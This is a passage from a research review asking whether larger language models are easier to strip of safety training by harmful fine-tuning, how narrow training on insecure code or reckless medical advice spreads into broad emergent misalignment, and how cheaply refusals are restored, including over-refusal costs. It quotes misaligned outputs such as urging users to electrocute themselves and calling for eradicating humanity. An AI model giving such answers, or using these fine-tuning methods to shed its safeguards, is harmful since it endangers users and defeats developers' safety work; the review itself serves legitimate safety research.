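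The 1B model stayed well short of full compliance under both attacks, probably more because it answers badly than because it holds its safety training more firmly. After the harmful fine-tuning, the quality of its answers to harmless trivia questions fell from 80% to 58%, while the 405B model's fell only from 97% to 92%. A stronger hint comes from Qwen2.5-0.5B, which complied with 74% of harmful questions before training on compliant answers and 51% afterwards. That drop makes sense only if the training damaged its ability to answer.

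Among the larger Qwen2.5 models, compliance after harmful fine-tuning fell slightly with size, from 98% at 7B to 95% at 32B and 92% at 72B. This is weak evidence that larger models resist fine-tuning better, because fine-tuning the 72B model on 50 safe answers, from a dataset containing many refusals, raised its compliance from 21% to 97%.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply compliance by knowledge to estimate how dangerous a model becomes. For Llama 3 after harmful fine-tuning, the product is about 0.33 at 1B, 0.53 at 8B and 0.68 at 405B. Most of the increase from 8B to 405B comes from knowledge, so the risk after such fine-tuning grows with size even where compliance hardly changes.

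To test gpt-oss-120b before release, OpenAI trained it further with rewards for complying with unsafe requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). With only mild tuning of the settings, refusals fell to nearly 0% and the model kept its abilities on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The experiment included no smaller model for comparison, but it shows that 120B parameters are not enough to protect a model. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model known to have had reported tests of this kind before release.

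### Does post-training leave a trace?

If safety training left something behind that fine-tuning couldn't reach, a post-trained model should end up less harmful than its base model after the same attacks. Hossain and colleagues found this in Qwen3 and the reverse in Llama 3. The table shows malicious averages from their second grader, a smaller model that gives lower marks than the main one:

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Difference |
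|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.03 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |

The Llama result at 8B has little to do with refusals, since the base and post-trained versions both refused 10% of requests. The post-trained version wrote slightly more specific and convincing answers. Some refusals did survive in Qwen3-4B, which refused 15% of requests against 9% for its base model, but at 8B the difference was only 11% against 10%. The effect was also weaker in the two smallest Qwen3 models, so the drop from 4B to 8B is not clear evidence that larger models retain less.

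The base models never had the post-training that the attacks are supposed to undo, yet their scores also rise between the smallest size and 8B, by 0.16 in Llama 3 and 0.07 in Qwen3. A higher score in a larger model is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that its safety training was weaker.

### The ceiling effect

So many models score near the top of the scale that we can't rank them by their final scores. The worst-case scores of the ordinary 7B to 8B models span only 0.04, less than half the spread that Fraser and colleagues got from random seeds alone.

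The highest score a model can reach in practice is also below 1. Llama 3 8B Instruct's malicious average of 0.85 combines a refusal rate of 10% with marks of 4.82 out of 5 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, those marks average about 0.95, and multiplying by the 0.90 of requests the model didn't refuse gives about 0.85. The base model also refuses 10%, so the remaining refusals probably don't come from Meta's safety training, and fine-tuning may have almost none of that training left to remove.

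When a strong attack pushes scores to the ceiling, it can hide a defense's effect against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues ran a weaker version of the LoRA attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. By tuning a defense called Booster against it, they cut Qwen3-8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the same defense left the score at 0.82 or higher.

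The same could be true of size. Bowen and colleagues found that larger models lost their safety training faster, but that difference could vanish from the final scores once an attacker has enough data and tries. The malicious average preserves slightly more of the difference than the worst case does. By the main grader, Qwen3-4B and its base model are 0.08 apart on the malicious average and 0.04 apart on the worst case. But nobody has computed that average for the 32B and 70B models, and at 7B to 8B the averages are as close together as the worst-case scores. Measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to break each model's safety training would separate the models better. The answer may not matter much to someone who already has the weights, since *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* estimates that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and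 cost tens of dollars.

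## Do larger models spread a narrow harmful lesson more widely?

In most of the experiments so far, the harmful training examples resembled the harmful test requests. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that the damage can spread much further. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. The model then began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, or called for eradicating humanity (recounted in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Training on secure code had no such effect. The experiment was the first to show this kind of spread, which is called emergent misalignment.

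The share of hostile answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein report that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with the eight questions, 7.5% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 0.2% after secure code. Alignment also fell more on some questions than on others. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average alignment of answers to "What is your wish?" was 98.0 after secure code and 65.9 after insecure code. For a message about feeling bored, the averages were 97.4 and 94.9.

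Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI confirmed the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They also trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each of these datasets caused more misalignment than the insecure code did, and training on correct answers to the same questions caused none.

Emergent misalignment can leave a model's refusals almost unchanged. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, GPT-4o refused 99.0% of the harmful requests in the StrongREJECT test before training on insecure code and 98.1% afterward. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, ran StrongREJECT on a 14B model they had misaligned with risky financial advice and also saw no strong effect. So a model might hold firmly to its refusals and still be easy to misalign with narrow training.

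The original study hinted that larger models are more susceptible, but it tested only a few models, with eight questions each.

### Thirteen models from 4B to 671B

A May 2026 study by Schreiber and Goldstein covers a much wider range of model sizes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and fine-tuned separate copies on secure code for comparison. They trained the open models using rank-32 LoRA for one pass over 5,400 examples, which took 43 updates. They set each model's learning rate by established rules of thumb and planned two runs per model with different seeds.

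Each fine-tuned model then wrote three completions for each of the 240 unfinished sentences described earlier, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The table shows how many points lower the score was after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code. An asterisk marks a difference with a p-value below 0.05.

| Model | Size | Type | First run | Second run |
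|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | post-trained | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | post-trained | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120B | post-trained | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | base | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70B | post-trained | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | base | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | post-trained | 0.29 | 0.24 |
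| gpt-oss-20b | 20B | post-trained | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | base | 0.07 | no result |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8B | post-trained | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | post-trained | −0.28 | 0.28 |

GPT-4o, which the study treats as a 200B model, had a difference of 2.38.

Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed a significant effect in both runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between size and the average difference (p = 0.012). They conclude that size strongly predicts how severe the misalignment is, and suggest that misalignment may appear reliably only in models above a minimum capacity.

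### Is there a threshold at 200B?

The published correlation of 0.67 is hard to reproduce. Averaging the two runs for each model and correlating the result with total parameters gives 0.79, or 0.75 with the logarithm of total parameters. The reason for the mismatch is unclear, but all three correlations are positive.

They also all depend on the largest models, as Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge. Without GPT-4o and the three open models above 200B, the correlation falls to 0.32 among the remaining nine. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.81, so the data are compatible with a strong positive trend below 200B, no trend, or a moderate negative one.

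Adding GPT-4o back raises the correlation to 0.72, so the result depends heavily on one model. The 200B figure is an outside estimate, and the size of the effect is also uncertain. The correlation uses a difference of 2.38 points out of 10, but the paper's appendix gives GPT-4o's scores on the same test as 77.0% and 90.4%, which would be a difference of only 1.34 points. With that figure, the correlation among the ten models would be 0.56.

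The threshold partly reflects the cutoff for statistical significance. In the first run, the difference was 1.02 points for Qwen3-235B (p < 0.001) and 0.99 points for Llama 3.1 70B (p = 0.051). The Llama model therefore counts as inconsistent, even though its average difference over both runs was larger, at 1.5 points compared with 1.1 for Qwen3-235B.

That Llama model and the other two with a significant increase in only one run are all base models, so they had no safety training to lose. The pattern is much clearer among the nine post-trained models, which are the ones that matter for firmness. The three largest all became more misaligned, and none of the six from 4B to 120B had a significant increase in either run. The correlation with size is 0.90, or 0.77 without DeepSeek-V3.1. Schreiber and Goldstein didn't plan this comparison, and splitting 13 models after seeing the results can exaggerate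 a pattern. But excluding the base models removes one source of noise for a good reason, and the remaining results are stronger evidence for an effect of size than the full set.

Among the post-trained Qwen3 models, the average difference rose with size, from 0.00 at 4B to 0.27 at 30B and 1.12 at 235B. The two post-trained Llama models show no such rise, with 0.20 at 8B and −0.02 at 70B, though they come from different releases. The gpt-oss models went from −0.97 at 20B to 0.23 at 120B. The negative figure would mean that insecure code left gpt-oss-20b better behaved than secure code did, but neither run was significant, so it may be noise.

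TruthfulQA, a different test that measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shows no sign of a threshold. Training on insecure code significantly worsened results on this test in 13 combinations of model and run, compared with seven on the unfinished sentences. Both 8B Llamas were among the models affected. Small models did learn something beyond the code, but it made them less truthful rather than more likely to talk of violence or power.

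### Bad medical advice misaligns every size

Schreiber and Goldstein then fine-tuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice. This time, all 12 became significantly more misaligned on the unfinished sentences, including the 4B model. The correlation between model size and the increase in misalignment was 0.90. If there is a threshold, it applies to insecure code and perhaps to similar lessons, but not to emergent misalignment in general. The medical results look more like a gradual increase with model size.

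However, the medical lesson is much closer to the test. Some of the unfinished sentences concern human safety and welfare, so a model that has learned to be reckless with patients could score badly just by applying what it was taught. Part of the 0.90 may therefore reflect larger models learning the lesson better, rather than spreading it more widely.

On TruthfulQA, which is further from the medical lesson, the correlation with size was weaker but still substantial, at 0.72 (p = 0.009). Seven of the 12 models became less truthful, including the 8B Llama Instruct model but not the 4B and 30B Qwen3 models, so the affected models weren't all larger than the unaffected ones.

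### Comparisons within families

Schreiber and Goldstein summarize three other studies that compared model sizes within a family, with conflicting results. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned reasoning models on bad medical advice and found about 42% misaligned answers in Qwen3-32B and between 0% and 9% in Qwen3-8B. Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is graded instead of doing the task properly. They saw more misalignment in larger models, but the effect was weak or absent in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Dickson and colleagues tested models from 1B to 32B, and by Schreiber and Goldstein's reading, the larger ones were less misaligned, though the correlation of −0.63 was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

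The most careful comparison of models below 100B is by Domingues and colleagues (November 2026). They fine-tuned eight open models, from 4B to 70B, on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code and bad medical, legal and financial advice. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, discrimination and giving dangerous information. For each dataset, they removed every test item on the same subject as the training data. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice was not tested on health questions. This avoids the overlap between training and test subjects that complicates Schreiber and Goldstein's medical results.

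Models start with different rates of bad behavior, so Domingues and colleagues express each increase as a share of the room left for it. If r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A rise from 20% to 40% gives 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A shift of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. These are the averages over all datasets and behaviors:

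| Model | Size | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 14B | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27B | 0.001 |

Domingues and colleagues find no clear relationship between a model's size and how widely it spreads the harmful lesson, with a correlation of about −0.06 across eight models. Differences between developers and releases are far larger than any effect of size. Qwen3.8's near-zero result may be weak evidence of how firmly the model holds its safety training. Most of its layers use an unusual design that LoRA only partly reached, so the fine-tuning may have affected it less.

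The two pairs from the same family are more informative. The 4B and 12B Gemma 3 models were statistically tied. In Qwen3, the larger model was slightly less susceptible, the opposite of what Chua and colleagues found with the same two sizes. The two studies used different data and tests, and Domingues and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which was the focus of Chua and colleagues' paper. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement.

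Among the eight behaviors, giving dangerous information is the closest to what safety training is meant to prevent. On this behavior, the larger model in each pair shifted less. The shift was 0.172 for Qwen3-8B and 0.088 for Qwen3-32B, and 0.105 for the 4B Gemma and 0.083 for the 12B. On hostility toward humans, the two Qwen3 models barely differed, at 0.235 and 0.244. These figures don't support the idea that larger models in this range lose their safety training more easily when the harmful lesson is about something else.

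The Qwen3 pair is limited evidence because each model had one run per dataset and all models trained at the same learning rate. The test also leaves out incoherent answers. After fine-tuning, the share of coherent answers fell by about 27 percentage points in the 8B model and 13 in the 32B, so the two scores are based on different selections of answers.

EMERGE also doesn't contradict the strongest part of Schreiber and Goldstein's results, because it includes no model above 70B. The two studies partly agree on insecure code. After Domingues and colleagues trained their eight models on it, the average misalignment rate on the eight original questions was 0.00. The same training still raised discrimination by 0.18 on their scale, so a model that passes the usual questions may have changed in other ways. Some of that rise could come from training on code of any kind, because Ministral's discrimination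 score rose by 0.275 even after training on secure code.

### More spread, or the same spread sooner?

A larger model could become more misaligned because it generalizes the harmful lesson more widely, or only because it reaches the same stage earlier, in which case a small model would catch up with enough training. Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, give some evidence about which explanation is right.

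They tested each checkpoint for misalignment and measured how much of the task the model had learned. If s is a model's score for writing secure code, which falls as it learns to write insecure code, then

task progress = (s at the start − s now) / (s at the start − s at the end).

They then looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure and secure versions didn't differ significantly. These are the seven runs in which misalignment appeared:

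| Model | Size | Last safe step, out of 40 | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 671B | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 671B | 8 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 235B | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 235B | 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 32 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 36 | 98.5% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment became detectable. In five of the seven runs, a developer could have stopped training early, kept at least 90% of the task performance and avoided measurable misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore describe emergent misalignment as a result of overtraining.

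OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give customers checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. This cut the gap between the insecure and secure versions from 2.38 points to 0.56 and kept 97.7% of the task performance. GPT-4o's high score therefore depends heavily on the learning rate, and the same could be true of differences between model sizes.

Larger models became misaligned earlier in training, except for the DeepSeek base model. Training stopped after one pass over the data, so a small model that would have become misaligned later, say at step 60, would look immune.

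But the timing of detection depends on the size of the effect. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a gap becomes significant once it reaches 0.6 points, and that three models drift by 0.06, 0.02 and 0.01 points per step. The test would detect misalignment in the first model at step 10 and in the second at step 30, and would still find nothing in the third after 40 steps, even though all three began to drift at the same time. We can't tell from the table whether the slower models would level off or eventually catch up.

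There is some direct evidence that misalignment can build up before the test detects it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave their early-stopped models instructions meant to bring out bad behavior, such as to be evil. Under three such instructions, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time. That is close to the fully trained version's 52% to 53% and well above the 21% to 27% of the version trained on secure code. Early stopping worked better in DeepSeek-V3.1. When told to be evil, the early-stopped model gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 74% for the fully trained version and 36% for the version trained on secure code.

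The medical results suggest that timing isn't the whole explanation. Misalignment became significant almost immediately at every size: the last safe checkpoint came at step 3 in the 4B model, step 4 in Qwen3-235B and step 3 in DeepSeek-V3.1, and DeepSeek's base model had no safe checkpoint. Larger models didn't become misaligned noticeably earlier, but they ended up more misaligned. This points toward a larger effect in larger models, though it could also mean that they learned the medical lesson more thoroughly. Early stopping helped little here because, by the last safe checkpoint, the models had on average made only 38.6% of their progress in reducing training error.

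A fairer comparison would match models by how much they have learned, not by how many training steps they have taken. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide a reason to do this. They fine-tuned 32B Qwen2.5 models and a few copies of Microsoft's Phi-4 on several harmful datasets. In most cases, misalignment rose as the models got better at predicting the training examples (that is, as their training loss fell). The researchers also varied the learning-rate schedule for one model to see whether it could learn the narrow lesson equally well but stay better aligned. Schedules that reached a similar loss showed no meaningful difference in alignment.

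If the same relationship holds across sizes, a large model could look more susceptible only because it reaches a lower loss in 43 steps. Researchers could test this by training a small model until its loss matches the large model's, then comparing how far the misalignment has spread in each. None of the size comparisons described here did this.

### Do better-aligned models fall further?

A model's initial alignment, as well as its size, might predict the damage. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with higher initial alignment scores lost more during training on insecure code. The correlation between the initial score and the change was −0.60 (p = 0.002), and controlling for size didn't change it. They suggest that emergent misalignment erodes existing alignment, so a model that starts with more can lose more.

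Comparing the insecure versions with the secure ones weakens that interpretation, because starting alignment didn't predict the difference between them (correlation −0.15, p = 0.50). Better-aligned models also lost more when they trained on secure code. Schreiber and Goldstein accept in their limitations section that the pattern probably reflects sensitivity to fine-tuning in general. Some of it may be arithmetic, since a model that starts near 10 has further to fall than one that starts at 5.

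The EMERGE results don't show better-aligned models worsening more after fine-tuning either. Qwen3.8 had the lowest rate of bad behavior before fine-tuning, averaging 13% over the eight behaviors, and it barely changed. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 both started at about 14%, but their shifts were 0.306 and 0.079. Ministral, which started at 17%, changed the most. If anything, models that started worse changed slightly more, but eight models are too few to establish that.

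Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test by holding the model's size constant. They compared the ordinary GPT-4o with a version that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before any harmful fine-tuning, about 7% of that version's answers counted as misaligned, mostly in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, the two models were about equally misaligned. At least in this case, safety training neither reduced emergent misalignment nor increased it.

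The result was different with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and a grader rewards some of them. When Wang and colleagues rewarded incorrect answers, versions of the reasoning model o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than the safety-trained version. They suggest that the starting point matters more here because the model learns from answers it wrote itself. Most of the size comparisons instead use fine-tuning on fixed examples, where starting alignment looks like a poor predictor of emergent misalignment.

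### How far the lesson lies from the test

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, propose that the spread depends on how closely a question resembles the training data. When a model reads a prompt, it represents it internally as a long list of numbers, and prompts that the model processes in similar ways get similar lists. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Li and colleagues averaged these lists over the prompts in the harmful dataset. They then measured how far each test prompt lay from that average:

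distance = 1 − cosine similarity.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. GPT-5.4 rated how evil each fine-tuned model's answers were on 822 test prompts, which were grouped by distance. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the closer groups got more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The same prompts showed almost no such pattern before fine-tuning (−0.07), so the closer ones weren't simply more provocative.

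This account helps explain why bad medical advice misaligned every model that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, while insecure code affected few. Unlike requests for code, requests for medical advice resemble the everyday questions in a typical test. To check that the format matters, Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. They did the same with a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences. Changing the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%.

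Rao and colleagues found that superficial features of the training examples, such as length, can also matter. Training their 14B Qwen2.5 model on safe financial advice seemed to make it resistant to later training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the lengths were similar, the researchers could misalign the model again. A difference between two model sizes could disappear in the same way if the models respond differently to the length or layout of the examples.

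Li and colleagues present their account as an alternative to the more popular one, in which fine-tuning activates a villainous character that the model learned from its pretraining text. Wang and colleagues support the character account with experiments on GPT-4o, in which they isolated an internal signal that is active in text by or about toxic characters. Strengthening this signal made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) locates a similar set of signals before any harmful fine-tuning, which suggests that the character already exists by then. Li and colleagues object that instructing a model to play an evil character, unlike fine-tuning, produces no link between distance and evil answers.

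Neither account by itself implies that larger models are more susceptible. A larger model might represent characters more distinctly, or group insecure code with other kinds of deception, and either could make the lesson spread more widely. But it might also distinguish a coding task more clearly from a conversation, which would confine the lesson to code. Li and colleagues used models from 14B to 32B and didn't look for a trend with size.

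Research on harmless training is also mixed. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 base models of 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B on the same worked mathematics problems. The larger models improved more on other kinds of tasks, while the smallest gained little or got worse and tended to copy the long style of the solutions without the reasoning. If harmful lessons spread the same way, a small model trained on insecure code would learn to write insecure code and little else. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found the opposite with reinforcement learning. Its larger models showed bigger gains, but the increase was greater in the subject they trained on than elsewhere, which suggests that they specialized more. The first study is the closer parallel, because most experiments on emergent misalignment also fine-tune models on fixed examples.

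Li and colleagues' measure offers an easy way to look for a cause. Before any harmful training, researchers could use it to check whether insecure code lies closer to ordinary questions in larger models than in smaller ones from the same family. If it does, the larger models should also spread the lesson more widely when all the models have learned it equally well.

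## Is safety easier to restore in larger models?

If larger models learn more from each harmful example, they might also learn more from each safety example, so retraining would restore their refusals sooner after damage. Experiments that restored safety in models of several sizes mostly found little difference between sizes, but they were too coarse to detect a moderate difference.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran an early study of small amounts of safety data, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, on models that had no safety training to restore. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on 20,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, plus 100 to 2,000 harmful instructions with safe answers, mostly refusals. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially.

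Adding more safety examples made the model overcautious about harmless questions, which is called over-refusal. With 2,000 examples, this happened on more than half of 50 questions that only sounded dangerous, such as one about killing weeds. The problem didn't show up on ordinary benchmarks, where the 7B model's scores on three tests of general ability all stayed within half a point of their earlier values. The 13B model followed a similar pattern, but Bianchi and colleagues say they don't know whether the number of safety examples a model needs changes with its size.

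### One example and ten updates

Zhang, He and colleagues (January 2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, reduced the safety data to a single example. They damaged several models' safety training with 100 harmful questions and answers, then trained each model on one short exchange in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant declines. They repeated this example ten times, making ten updates to the weights. Qi and colleagues had needed only five updates to break Llama-2-7b-Chat, so removing refusals and restoring them seem to take similarly little training.

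The table gives attack success rates on 330 harmful requests. The last two columns come from a repeat with 1,000 harmful examples.

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | Restored | After 1,000 harmful examples | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 100.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 10.6% |

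All three models ended up a little safer than they started, and ten times as much harmful data hardly changed the result. The method even worked when the harmful data included the same question about security checks with a harmful answer. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 96.4% to 0% with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's service requires.

The single example contains more information than it seems to, because the researchers selected it from 256 candidates. They looked for the one that would bring the model's answers to harmful requests closest to the original model's without changing its answers on ordinary tasks. A careless choice would still have undone most of the damage. Harmful fine-tuning had raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat to 95.2%. Refusals on specific topics lowered it to between 0.6% (illegal activity) and 16.4% (malware), and three general refusals lowered it to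 0.3% or less.

A model that refused every request would also have an attack success rate of 0%. Zhang, He and colleagues can rule out that extreme because Llama 3.1 scored 97.3% on a database-query task before restoration and 97.1% after it. But they did not test the model on harmless requests that sound harmful. It could still be overcautious, as Bianchi and colleagues' model was despite doing well on ordinary tests.

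A related experiment gives some reason to suspect over-refusal. The researchers added the safety correction directly to the weights of a damaged Llama 2 model and varied its strength. Below a strength of 0.8 the model stayed unsafe, and above 1.2 it began to reject harmless requests so often that its task score fell rapidly. The single-example method could have caused milder over-refusal without affecting scores on database queries. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a design that would detect this. It trains models on 1,000 safe responses and 100 harmless queries that sound dangerous, then measures over-refusal on a separate set of 150 such queries.

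### Larger doses can restore less

*When Safety Routing Breaks*, from September 2026, also reports that safety recovers quickly after fine-tuning on harmless data damages it. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B back to 0%. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. General abilities mostly stayed the same during this repair, but in the versions with the most safety training, accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell by 11 points for Llama and 13 for Qwen.

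In an April 2026 comparison, Zhang, Li and colleagues, whose attacks on 7B to 9B models appeared earlier, found safety harder to restore. They tried to repair Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with six training methods and 950 safety examples covering 19 kinds of harm. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one, was usually the most effective, but it noticeably reduced Llama's general abilities. The other methods often repaired the damage only partly.

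The 950 examples probably achieved less than the single example partly because of their content. The single example was a flat refusal that the model saw ten times, while a preference dataset only guarantees that one answer is safer than the other. The safer answer may be a cautious discussion that teaches the model little about refusing. The two studies also used different attacks and test questions. We can therefore learn little about a model from the number of safety examples unless every model in the comparison gets the same ones.

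Repair doesn't necessarily return a model to its original state. Zhang, Li and colleagues attacked and repaired Llama 3.1 five times in a row. With each round, the model tended to be slightly less unsafe after the attack and slightly less safe after the repair, and its general abilities declined modestly.

### The claim that size doesn't matter

Zhang, He and colleagues claim that training on one safety example restores safety equally well in models of any size. They base this on an experiment with Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B. They damaged each model's safety with 100 harmful examples, and all three recovered within ten passes over the safety example.

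That result shows that a 70B model isn't much harder to repair. But two models that both recover within ten passes can recover at very different speeds. Suppose one model closes 80% of the remaining gap to full recovery with each pass and another closes 40%. The first will be within 1% of full recovery after three passes and the second after ten, so the first is more than three times as fast. The experiment also couldn't show that a larger model needs fewer examples, because no model can need fewer than one.

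The researchers also offer a theorem. Let L(θ) be the model's loss on the safety example when its weights are θ, and let L* be the lowest loss it can reach. A lower loss means the model reproduces the refusal better. The theorem makes two assumptions about L.

The first concerns curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Near every point that training visits, some matrix H must bound the curvature. Its largest eigenvalue (the curvature in the steepest-bending direction) is at most ℓ, and its effective rank is at most r, where

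effective rank of H = (sum of H's eigenvalues) / (largest eigenvalue of H).

If the eigenvalues are 10, 5, 5 and any number of zeros, the effective rank r is (10 + 5 + 5) / 10 = 2. A small r means the loss curves sharply in only a few directions, even if the model has billions of weights.

The second assumption, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, is that the loss has no flat regions where training could stall before reaching the minimum. For some positive number μ,

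½ ‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ (L(θ) − L*),

where ∇L(θ) is the gradient, the slope that training follows downhill. With a step size η of at most 1/(ℓr), each update then shrinks the excess loss by at least a fixed proportion:

L(θ after the update) − L* ≤ (1 − μη) (L(θ before the update) − L*).

To bring the excess loss below a small number ε, training needs a number of updates of order

r × (ℓ / μ) × log((starting loss − L*) / ε).

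The number of parameters, d, doesn't appear in this formula, and Zhang, He and colleagues conclude that convergence doesn't depend on model size.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because r, ℓ, μ and the starting loss could all change with model size. The theorem takes r as given. If r rose from 20 in a 7B model to 60 in a 70B model and nothing else changed, the bound would triple. The paper's evidence for a small r comes only from models of 7B to 8B, where the 20 largest components of the safety gradient accounted for 86% to 95% of its energy (the sum of their squares). This evidence is indirect, because r describes the curvature rather than the gradient. Some of the concentration is automatic, since a weight matrix's gradient from one example can't have more independent directions than the example has tokens.

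The dimension d drops out of the formula even without low effective rank. To limit how much curvature can reduce each update's progress, the proof uses the sum of H's eigenvalues, which is at most ℓr. But an update moves the weights in a single direction, where the curvature is at most ℓ. Using ℓ gives the standard result for gradient descent under the second assumption, which allows a step size of 1/ℓ and needs on the order of (ℓ/μ) × log((starting loss − L*)/ε) updates. This bound contains neither d nor r, and it's never worse than the theorem's because r is at least 1. It would apply equally to harmful fine-tuning, or any other fine-tuning that met the assumptions, so it can't explain why safety in particular should return quickly.

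Both formulas also give upper limits on the time needed, so a larger model could recover much faster without contradicting either. They describe the loss on one exchange about security checks, so they don't explain the experiment's surprising result that learning this exchange restored refusals to hundreds of other requests.

### Restoration at several sizes

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied recovery in more detail in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, though they tested for bias and toxicity instead of refusals. They trained three sizes of GPT-2 (334M, 774M and 1.5B) and LLaMA 7B on safe examples, then on a mixture in which half the examples were unsafe, and then on safe examples again.

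The bias test asks questions about people that the text doesn't answer. The right response is "unknown", but a biased model answers with a stereotype. In the 7B model, the bias score rose from 0.00 to 0.57 after training on the unsafe mixture and fell to 0.01 after retraining. Toxicity rose from 0.03 to 0.45 and fell to 0.05.

Zhao and colleagues report that models of different sizes recovered at similar speeds. Larger models had become more biased after the same harmful training, so if they got back to nearly zero in the same time, they must have lost more bias per step. That would fit the idea that each example, harmful or safe, changes a large model more. But the researchers compared speeds using the general shape of the training curves, and didn't count how many safe examples each model needed to get below a fixed bias score.

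They found a clearer effect of size in what the models forgot. For each example in the unsafe mixture, they measured how closely the model's output matched the answer it had learned, using the overlap in words, both before retraining and during it:

forgetting = overlap before retraining − overlap now.

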